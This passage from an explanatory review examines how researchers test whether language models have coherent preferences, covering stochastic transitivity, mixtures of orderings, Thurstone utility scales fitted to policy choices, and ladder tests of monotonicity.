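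### What can produce a cycle

A model that compares options on several criteria can give cyclic answers without any randomness. Suppose it picks the policy that raises more revenue if the difference is at least 15 billion a year, and otherwise picks the simpler policy. Policy X raises 40 billion and is the simplest, Y raises 50 billion, and Z raises 60 billion and is the most complicated. The model picks X over Y and Y over Z because they are simpler, then Z over X because it raises more revenue. The model follows a stable rule, but the rule doesn't put the three policies in order, so repeating the questions will produce the same cycle.

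In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to provoke this behaviour in people. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. Neighbouring gambles seem about equally likely to pay, so a person may choose the larger prize. When comparing the first and last gambles, the same person may choose the better chance. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a model of comparison by criteria to data from six replications of Tversky's task. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many of those people violated the weak form of transitivity as the model predicted.

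Noise can also be correlated across options. In some trials, a model may reason about inequality, which would raise the utility of both a wealth tax and a higher minimum wage. The choice between those two would then be less noisy than the choice between either of them and vouchers. He and Natenzon show that, with normally distributed utilities, such correlation can violate the strong form of stochastic transitivity but never the moderate form, so it can't create a true majority cycle. Noise can create one if it is specific to pairs of options rather than to the options themselves, or if the utilities aren't normally distributed.

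The remaining possibility is a mixture of orderings. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. In 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She is picking the nearer place each time, although the student suspects that she is irrational. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays, so each day has its own consistent ranking by distance.

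The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for majority votes in 1785. The mixture of three rankings in the first section is an example. If ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 1/3, then A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. For a language model, the wording of the prompt, the role it has adopted or the start of its reasoning could determine which ranking it uses, as the day of the week does in the earlier example.

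### The triangle inequality

A mixture can produce a cycle only up to a certain strength. Consider the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". Any one ordering makes at most two of them true. The choice probabilities from a mixture are averages over its orderings, so around a cycle they can't add up to more than 2:

p(A over B) + p(B over C) + p(C over A) ≤ 2

Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. The Condorcet mixture gives a sum of exactly 2, which is the limit. If a model followed the cycle with a probability of 0.9 on each pair, the sum would be 2.7. No mixture of orderings could produce that sum, so the answers would rule out even a plural preference. The rule about revenue and simplicity gives a sum of 3.

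| p(A over B) | p(B over C) | p(A over C) | Strictest form of stochastic transitivity met | Sum around the cycle | Could a mixture of orderings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Strong | 1.55 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Moderate | 1.65 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Weak | 1.75 | Yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | None | 2.00 | Yes, just |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Weak | 2.10 | No |
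| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | None | 2.70 | No |

The fourth and fifth rows show that answers can satisfy either the weak form or the triangle inequality while violating the other. The fifth row is from the same story by Regenwetter and colleagues, in which the student envies a friend whose adviser looks more consistent. The friend's adviser has no majority cycle, yet can't be picking the nearest place. Someone who is nearer to A than to B 90% of the time, and nearer to B than to C 90% of the time, must be nearer to A than to C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violations of the weak form don't show that a person's preferences are intransitive.

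A clear violation of the triangle inequality excludes every random utility model without ties, whatever the shape of its noise and however strongly its utilities are correlated. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, bases this result on a theorem that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak published in 1960. According to the theorem, these models produce exactly the same choice probabilities as mixtures of strict orderings. This is because each draw of utilities puts the options in some order, and any ordering can be written as a list of utilities.

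For up to five options, satisfying the inequality on every triple also guarantees that some mixture fits. Longer lists require more inequalities, 910 in all for six options and at least 488 million for eight. A researcher with ten policies can still check every triple, but passing doesn't prove that a mixture exists.

Human choices rarely violate the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 20 studies, some of which had used options designed to elicit intransitive choices, and found violations about as often as sampling error would produce. One part of the reanalysis covered 107 data sets that pooled many people, and only four of these violated the limit significantly. This doesn't refute Ranyard and Taylor's account, because someone who violates the weak form can still stay under the limit.

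Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that the approach assumes a new random draw from the mixture on every choice. People remember their earlier choices, so experimenters put unrelated questions in between. The assumption suits a language model better if each pair comes in a new conversation, with no record of earlier answers. But totals from separate conversations can't show whether a model would give a consistent ranking within one conversation, as the adviser would if the student asked about all three pairs on the same day. In a shared conversation, though, a model may also stay consistent simply because it can read its earlier answers.

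For one-token answers, changing the temperature keeps the choice probabilities in the same order, so at any temperature above 0 it doesn't affect whether they satisfy weak, moderate or strong transitivity. It does change the sum around a cycle. At a temperature of 0.5, a probability of 2/3 becomes 4/5, and the Condorcet sum rises from 2 to 2.4. At 0 the sum reaches 3. A low temperature can therefore push the sum over its limit, and a high one can hide a violation, so researchers should report the sum at temperature 1.

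Even a sum well above 2 doesn't prove that a model's preferences are intransitive, because forced choice makes the model pick between options even when it hasn't ranked them. Suppose a model ranks A above B but has no ranking of either against C. If some habit leads it to pick B over C and C over A, the answers form a perfect cycle, although only the choice of A over B reflects a preference. The cycle does prove that the model lacks the complete ordering a researcher needs to place the three options on one scale.

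### Gambles put to Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 for both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings. Five were base models and five were assistants, which Meta labels "chat" or "instruct". The models chose between gambles from five sets of five, three of which came from Tversky's study. Each pair appeared in both orders, with ten random seeds and in six formats that varied how the chances and prizes were written. Each model therefore gave 20 answers per pair in each format, for a total of 60,000 trials across all models. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning.

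For each combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors, one for the mixture form of transitivity and one for the weak form. Each Bayes factor compares how well that form predicts the data with how well a rival hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities predicts them. They counted a value below 0.316 as a violation. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell that low, ten for the mixture and one for the weak form. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, so notation may have affected the result even though the gambles were the same.

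The base models' fit to the mixture is weak evidence that they had preferences. If a model always answers "Gamble 1", every pair splits evenly and the probabilities around any cycle add up to 1.5, which is within the limit. Only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options are compatible with a mixture, so the Bayes factor would strongly support the mixture. The test of the weak form would be inconclusive, because even splits lie on the border between orderings and cycles. Song and colleagues found that base models' answers consistently fit the mixture better than the weak form. This could be explained by genuine preferences that vary or by answers that had little to do with the gambles.

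### Seven models against one noisy ordering

Chawla and colleagues asked whether language models have more than one ordering. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, none of them political. Each model compared every pair in lists of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per list. It chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and under four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian, and labelled the options with random letters.

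The researchers first tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain the answers. They ranked the items by average win rate, took every triple in that order, and measured how far p(A over C) fell short of the minimum that the strong form requires. Even if the true probabilities met the strong form, sampling error would push the average shortfall above zero, so they needed a benchmark. To make one, they fitted the increasing curve that best predicted each choice probability from the gap between two items' win rates, then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from that curve.

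The models' shortfalls exceeded the benchmark in nearly every case. They still exceeded it when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and option order fixed, so these two influences can't be the whole explanation. The size of the excess varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median excess was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but trivial. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, it was 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

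The next step was to fit several orderings. The starting point was the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score θ and sets

p(A over B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

A gap of one point between two scores gives a probability of 0.73. In this model, odds multiply along a chain. If p(A over B) is 0.7 and p(B over C) is 0.6, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, so the odds of A over C must be 3.5 to 1. That is a probability of 0.78, so the earlier example with 0.65 doesn't fit the model.

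Chawla and colleagues added two features. With some probability, the model flips a fair coin instead of following the scores. They included this because language models sometimes say they are picking at random. Otherwise, the model draws one of up to five lists of scores, each with its own weight, and answers according to that list. The effective number of orderings summarises the weights. Two lists with equal weight count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The table gives the estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

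| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

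The human answers to the Moral Machine split into three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people over those groups. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering that resembled the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family, had two orderings that matched neither of these human ones, and the overall rankings of the two Gemma models were almost unrelated. The number of human orderings isn't directly comparable with the number for each model, because the human answers come from many people, who may hold different views, while each model's answers come from one system.

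Several orderings don't necessarily indicate several sets of values. Cities have a correct order by population, yet four of the seven models seemed to have two or more orderings of them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items, but they interpret the moral results, which show the same statistical pattern, as a plurality of values. A model with patchy knowledge of land value taxes could likewise seem to have several sets of political values when it is only confused about that policy.

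To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers removed a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the table shows more than one ordering for most models on those two tasks. Figures close to 5 also call for caution, because the model allows at most five orderings and, in tests on artificial data, it recovered the true parameters less well when there were five.

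### What the rejection excludes

Chawla and colleagues define a random utility model as a fixed score for each item plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item. Such a model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so their test is evidence against models of this kind. It doesn't support their broader claim that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the intransitivities, because random utility models in Block and Marschak's wider sense can violate even weak stochastic transitivity, as the Condorcet mixture shows.

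A Thurstone model, in which each option's utility follows a normal distribution, can produce failures of the strong form when the distributions have different spreads. Suppose the carbon tax has an average utility of 2.16, the wealth tax 1.42 and vouchers 0. The two taxes each have a standard deviation of 1, and vouchers have one of 5.5, perhaps because "school vouchers" could mean many different schemes. If the draws are independent, the carbon tax beats the wealth tax with probability 0.70, the wealth tax beats vouchers with probability 0.60, and the carbon tax beats vouchers with probability 0.65. These probabilities are the same as in the example that fails the strong form, but here they come from a single utility scale. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, so failures of the strong form don't refute it.

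Majority cycles are stronger evidence because no Thurstone model can produce one, with or without correlation. In these models, the option with the higher average utility always wins the majority. If the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers is more than sampling error, it rules out every Thurstone model. But the average shortfall combines such cycles with mild failures like 0.65 against 0.70, and doesn't show how much each contributes. Testing the weak and moderate forms separately would help distinguish them. Chawla and colleagues also report a second measure, but it tracks departures from the rule that the probability of going round a cycle must be the same in both directions. That rule characterises the Bradley–Terry model and is even stricter than the strong form.

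A majority cycle still wouldn't prove that a model has several coherent sets of values. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are drawn independently, with A equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B to be 1, 6 or 8, and C to be 3, 5 or 7. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three have an average utility of 5. Block and Marschak's theorem implies that some mixture of orderings would give the same probabilities, but here the orderings result only from noise in the utilities.

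The results show that failing the test doesn't imply having several orderings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture model had exactly one ordering, and in all eight the answers still violated the strong form by more than the benchmark allowed. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excesses in the study, about 0.077, and an effective number of 1.00. Uneven noise or cycles too strong for any mixture could explain these cases. Testing the triangle inequality would help to decide between the two explanations, but the study compares mixtures only with single orderings and doesn't test whether any mixture fits.

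The number of orderings is also uncertain because the researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled across all wordings and option orders, although they had fixed both when they tested transitivity. If a model ranks jokes differently when it plays a comedian, the fit may produce two orderings even though each prompt has only one. Different mixtures can also produce the same pairwise totals. An even split on every pair of three policies could come from two opposite orderings or all six possible orderings, equally weighted in either case, and a claim of political neutrality would mean something different in each.

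Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from a mixture of orderings, and that nothing outside the pairwise answers confirms the orderings they infer. They suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. For policies, a researcher could also run a simpler check by asking for a complete ranking of the carbon tax, the wealth tax and vouchers in one reply, and repeating the request in 100 new conversations. Two political outlooks would produce two groups of rankings that disagree about all three policies. With a single scale and uneven noise, the carbon tax would usually stay above the wealth tax, while the position of vouchers would vary from first to last.

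## Fitting one utility scale to policy choices

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known case for a single ordering, Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility scale to the choices of each of 23 models and concluded that large models have coherent values, including political ones. The scales predict most choices between very different outcomes but are less reliable for close alternatives, and a good fit doesn't show what a model is ranking.

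### Building the scale

The main experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and included policies such as a national carbon tax. The researchers used the forced-choice prompt from the first section, with the options in both orders, and usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead chose pairs adaptively. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a provisional scale to the answers. They then asked about new pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and few comparisons so far, refitted the scale and repeated the process. This gave more accurate scales than choosing the same number of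 pairs at random. Other researchers have varied this step. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a fit based on 12,500 adaptive comparisons among 500 items, a tenth of the possible pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios.

The scale itself is a Thurstone model. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then

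p(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose a carbon tax has a mean of 1, school vouchers have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then picks the carbon tax in 92% of trials. If the standard deviation for vouchers is 2 instead, the figure falls to 69%.

A program searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. Because items can have different variances, the fitted probabilities can violate the strong form of stochastic transitivity, but they must satisfy the moderate form. The version in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives every item the same variance, so its fitted probabilities must satisfy the strong form too.

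The researchers tested the scale by using it to predict the model's choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the scale and the model's answers favour the same option. This held-out accuracy does not reflect the strength of the preference, so a predicted probability of 0.51 counts as correct even if the model picked that option in 99% of trials.

Held-out accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. More capable models also gave more lopsided answers and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The researchers could also predict an outcome's mean and variance from the model's internal activations, and in larger models these predictions worked almost as well as the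 fitted scale.

### A political map with simulated politicians

For the political part of the study, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for US policy on subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration. One was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage states to do the same. They fitted a scale to each model's choices among these proposals, which gave every model 150 utilities, one for each proposal.

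For comparison, the researchers made similar lists for more than 30 politicians and party averages. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, answer as each politician rather than questioning the politicians themselves. The prompts began with a line such as "You are Joe Biden."

The researchers then used principal component analysis to plot the lists on a map. The first component is the weighted sum of the 150 utilities that varies most from one list to the next, and it clearly separated left from right. The language models clustered together on the map, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers.

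The map therefore shows where models stand relative to Llama's impressions of politicians. Llama did distinguish between them. The utilities of its simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of its simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and only 0.13 with those of its simulated Donald Trump. But this doesn't show that the simulated Sanders would make the same choices as the real one. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the positions may be out of date, since Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

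Language models have done poorly at simulating real voters. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave language models the profiles of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults and asked them to make the same policy choices as those people had faced. Across 27 combinations of model and temperature in Chile, the simulated person agreed with the real one 51% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the main comparisons across the three countries, the variance of the simulated people's positions on a fitted map was at most 10.5% of the variance of the real people's positions.

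The simulated Chileans could also be too partisan. When the profiles included each person's position on a left–right scale, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia could use Qwen3 32B's simulated choices and basic demographic data to tell left from right with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% when they used the real people's choices. The test did not include Llama, and well-known politicians may be easier to imitate than anonymous Chileans. But if Llama has the same tendency, its Democrats will be too similar to one another, as will its Republicans, and the left–right axis will look neater than it is in real politics.

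*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer map, which uses 136 proposals and reuses the politicians that Llama simulated. Phan and colleagues calculated the axis from 38 politicians and party platforms alone, then placed the models on it.

| Simulated politician or tested model | Position on the first component |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (simulated) | −11.6 |
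| Joe Biden (simulated) | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Tulsi Gabbard (simulated) | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney (simulated) | +9.5 |
| Donald Trump (simulated) | +9.7 |
| Ted Cruz (simulated) | +10.6 |

These models are far apart, unlike those that clustered together in 2025. GPT-5.5 is close to the simulated Biden, while Grok 4.3 is right of the midpoint. The table puts the simulated Romney and Trump in almost the same place, which is a reason to doubt the simulation.

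The first component accounts for 76.6% of the variation among the simulated politicians, but it may account for much less among the models, which could differ in ways that these politicians do not. A model's position on the axis summarises how much more its ranking resembles one party's simulated ranking than the other's. This position doesn't show that the model ranks policies for the same reasons, or that it would keep the same position in a different task.

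### Retraining toward a simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's utilities, using as the target a citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected citizens who discuss an issue and make recommendations. They simulated the assembly too, again with Llama 3.3 70B.

For each question, the researchers drew six citizen profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and state. They assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability, and Llama cast one vote on each citizen's behalf. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. On 2,550 questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its position on the political map also moved, and the researchers report that its bias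 there was visibly smaller.

The experiment shows that training can change a model's pairwise answers and that the change extends to new pairs. But the model had probably seen most of the outcomes in those new pairs during training, because the 12,746 questions covered only 373 outcomes and each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average.

The target may not deserve to be called a citizen assembly, because the simulated citizens voted without any discussion and none were independents. The instructions also differed by party, with "do not assume far left ideologies" for Democrats and "do not assume moderate ideologies" for Republicans. This difference pushes the target to the right, perhaps to offset a left lean in how Llama simulates voters. A model that matches this target is closer to the centre only if the instructions happened to correct the simulation by the right amount.

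Six votes are also a noisy target. If 60% of a large simulated population favoured one option, six random members would give it a majority only 54% of the time. They would split evenly 28% of the time and favour the other option 18% of the time.

### Seven newer models

The fitting method still works on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied it to seven models as a first step toward testing whether the preferences affect a model's work. One of their four sets of options contained 136 policies, which form 9,180 pairs. They held out 459 of these pairs, fitted a Thurstone model to choices on some of the others, and used it to predict the held-out answers.

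| Model | Held-out accuracy on policies |
|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.958 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.941 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.928 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.919 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.919 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.889 |
| Mean | 0.921 |

With 459 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. Policies were the hardest of the four sets to predict. The mean was 0.986 for options such as saving 1,000 Christians or one atheist, where many of the comparisons can be decided by the numbers. Zhou and Ackerman used temperature 0, whereas Mazeika and colleagues mostly used 1, so Zhou and Ackerman's choice probabilities contain less information about how strong each preference is.

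The models' rankings had much in common. At least five of the seven put a total nationwide abortion ban among their three lowest policies, and five put a larger, fully refundable child tax credit among their three highest. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 both ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal first.

### Why a good fit may be cheap

Ajayi and colleagues, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, object that utility scales "come cheap". Applied to political preferences, the argument runs as follows:

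1. A utility scale fits any answers that follow a complete and transitive ordering, whatever the basis of that ordering.
2. Rules without political content can produce such an ordering.
3. A scale fitted to the results of such a rule will also predict held-out pairs.
4. If the options on a list are far apart, even a noisy chooser will rarely produce a cycle.
5. Therefore, high held-out accuracy and few cycles don't show that a model has political preferences.

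Choosing by description length, the habit described in the first section, is a transitive rule without political content. Another is picking the policy that departs least from the status quo. Neither rule inherently favours the left or the right. For example, a status quo rule would rank a small change in income tax above both a total ban on abortion and a Green New Deal.

Held-out accuracy can't detect these rules because the options in the held-out pairs also appear in the pairs used to fit the scale. If a model always picks the shorter text, the fitted scale will roughly rank the descriptions by length, so it will predict the held-out answers very well. Researchers could probably predict such a scale from the model's activations too, since a model that follows a length rule must represent length somehow.

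The Thurstone formula gives the effect of distance. For example, three options might have equally spaced means and a standard deviation of 1 each, with each pair asked about once.

| Gap between neighbouring means | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.03% |

The noise is the same in every row, so cycles become rarer only because the options are spaced further apart. On a list that includes a kayak, $500,000 and a devastating asteroid strike, many triples will have large gaps in utility. A model with a cycle rate below 1% can therefore still give quite inconsistent answers about options that are close together.

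Held-out accuracy has the same weakness when the pairs are a random sample. If the means of 136 policies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 14% of random pairs will have a gap smaller than 0.25. A scale that predicted all the other pairs correctly, but did no better than chance on these, would score 93%. That is slightly above the average that Zhou and Ackerman report for policies.

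High accuracy can mean little without a baseline. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted a more complex model, with a two-dimensional map of people and proposals, to the choices of their simulated Chileans. It predicted 85.0% of one language model's held-out answers, the best result in the Chilean test, but always guessing the most common answer would have been right 80.9% of the time.

A good fit is still informative despite this objection. Random answers to thousands of pairs would not produce one, and neither would a habit of always picking option A, once the researcher averages over both orders of the options. The rankings are also evidence against the simplest rules. A rule favouring the status quo would not put a $2 trillion programme first, and a rule based on description length would be unlikely to put a larger child tax credit near the top and an abortion ban at the bottom.

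The model's answers could still follow a less obvious rule. The lowest-ranked policies in Zhou and Ackerman's results include the abortion ban, harsher punishments, mass deportation, compulsory military service and a ban on end-to-end encryption. The highest-ranked ones mostly offer money or relax a penalty. A preference for helping over forbidding and punishing could explain much of this pattern. To distinguish it from a left-wing preference, a researcher would need to add bans that the left supports and benefits that the right supports. A single utility scale could also fit well if the answers came from a mixture of orderings that disagreed only about policies ranked close together.

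### Ladders of similar options

The objection implies that we should look for incoherence in near-ties. Ajayi and colleagues created near-ties by having Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome from *Utility Engineering*, which made a ladder of seven steps. For the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes," the bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is a happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

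The researchers started with 146 ladders and kept only those for which GPT-5.5 chose the better version in at least 95% of comparisons within the ladder and put all seven versions in the intended order. A further check tested whether each step changed only the intended property. One hundred ladders passed, and 29 of them concerned US politics and policies.

They then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements. They ran each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each option order. The seven win rates for each ladder and statement form a curve, and each model produced about 3,000 curves. If a model prefers a better version to a worse one, and the worse one to saving an alligator, it should also prefer the better version to saving the alligator. A curve counts as monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

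| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

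The average was 59.5%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better version 97.3% of the time on average. So they recognised which version was better, but often failed to apply that ranking when they compared each version with something outside the ladder. For example, when Ajayi and colleagues had GLM-4.5 Hybrid compare the happiness ladder with saving an alligator's life, the win rate fell from the third step to the fourth and again from the sixth to the seventh.

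Reasoning before answering raised the share of monotone curves in five of the six models tested both ways, and by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. This conflicts with the steady improvement with size that Mazeika and colleagues found, although three sizes of one family are limited evidence about scale. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

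The test includes 29 political ladders, but it provides less evidence about political disagreement than that number implies. The researchers excluded proposals that are either adopted or not, such as a flat income tax or the abolition of the Electoral College, because they couldn't write intermediate versions. GPT-5.5 also had to accept one direction on each ladder as better, which favours policies where people broadly agree on what counts as an improvement.

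### Noise, strictness and a possible reply

A fall in the win rate can be a serious problem for a single scale without creating a cycle. Suppose a language model always picks the fifth step over the fourth, and picks the fourth over the alligator in 80% of trials. The Thurstone model then requires the fifth step to beat the alligator at least 80% of the time. A true win rate of 70% would violate moderate stochastic transitivity, and no choice of means and variances could produce it. But the language model would still pick the fifth step over the alligator in most trials, and its majority choices would form a cycle only if that rate fell below 50%. The share of monotone curves does not distinguish falls that create a cycle from falls that do not.

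Sampling noise could lower the score considerably, even for a perfectly coherent model. If a model's true win rate rose steadily from 20% on the first step to 80% on the last, with 20 independent trials per step, the observed curve would be monotone only 19% of the time. The actual trials were far from independent, because a model at temperature 0 mostly repeats itself. Ajayi and colleagues also report that win rates were usually close to 0 or 1, where there is little sampling noise.

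Temperature 0 creates a different problem by exaggerating small changes near a tie. If a model's underlying probability of picking the ladder option falls from 51% to 49%, the recorded win rate can drop from 1 to 0. The setting can also hide incoherence, since a fall from 90% to 60% would not show up.

Ajayi and colleagues define two statistics that would help measure the role of noise, but their results tables include neither. The first is the chance that a resampled curve would be monotone, and the second is the number of falls too large for sampling error to explain.

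The criterion is also strict because a fall at any one of six steps makes the curve fail. If the steps failed independently, an average of 59.5% of curves being monotone would mean that about 92% of individual steps were in the right order. The best-fitting monotone curve also explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and for 95% of the combinations of model and ladder, knowing the step significantly improved predictions of held-out choices.

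Counting flat curves as monotone also raises the scores, because a model passes if it always picks the alligator, however happy the human is. This matters most for Claude Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves were monotone, but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without clear evidence that the model responded to the improvements.

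The base model's score of 10.1% probably exaggerates its incoherence. The researchers read its answers from token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so it gained little from flat curves and failed whenever a probability fell even slightly. Since 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend, the low score can't be mainly due to strong trends in the wrong direction, as the researchers suggest.

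Some of the falls may come from the wording of the ladders. Only nine of the original 146 ladders clearly passed the check that each step changed only the intended property. The researchers removed 22 that clearly failed and kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step is the short original sentence, while the versions around it are longer and more detailed. A model that favoured detailed descriptions would tend to show a fall at the fourth step, and one of GLM-4.5 Hybrid's two falls occurred there. If wording did cause falls, the test would measure incoherent values less accurately, but this would also support the suspicion that pairwise choices partly reflect wording.

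Mazeika and colleagues could reply that they claimed only that one scale explains most choices, and does so better in more capable models. A random utility model allows for errors near ties. Their adaptive method also selects many close pairs, so the scale doesn't rest only on easy comparisons. They could add that when Zhou and Ackerman tested options that differed only in the number of lives saved, the fitted utilities rose with the number almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

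This reply counts against the view that the models have no ordering at all, but it is a weaker defence of the scale's details. Zhou and Ackerman's correlation describes fitted utilities, which average over many comparisons and can hide the local reversals that Ajayi and colleagues looked for. Numbers are also easier to rank than versions of a policy. Random errors near ties can't explain a true fall in the win rate when the model reliably prefers the better version in a direct comparison.

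The evidence supports broad claims about policies, such as that GPT-5.4 mini ranks a larger child tax credit above a total ban on abortion when asked in this format. It gives much less support for claiming that the model prefers one version of the tax credit to another, or for placing the model at a precise position on a political map. Researchers could make the fits more informative by reporting held-out accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. They could also check how well the length and tone of the descriptions alone predict each scale.

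## When order, wording or answer format changes the choice

The utility scales in the previous section describe a ranking of policies only if a model's answers depend on the policies and not on how the researcher asks about them. Economists and psychologists call this condition invariance, meaning that logically equivalent versions of a question should get the same answer. For choice probabilities, p(A over B) should be the same in every frame. A frame is a feature of the question, such as order or wording, that leaves the options unchanged. The revealed preference axioms presuppose invariance because they describe a choice only by the menu and the option picked from it.

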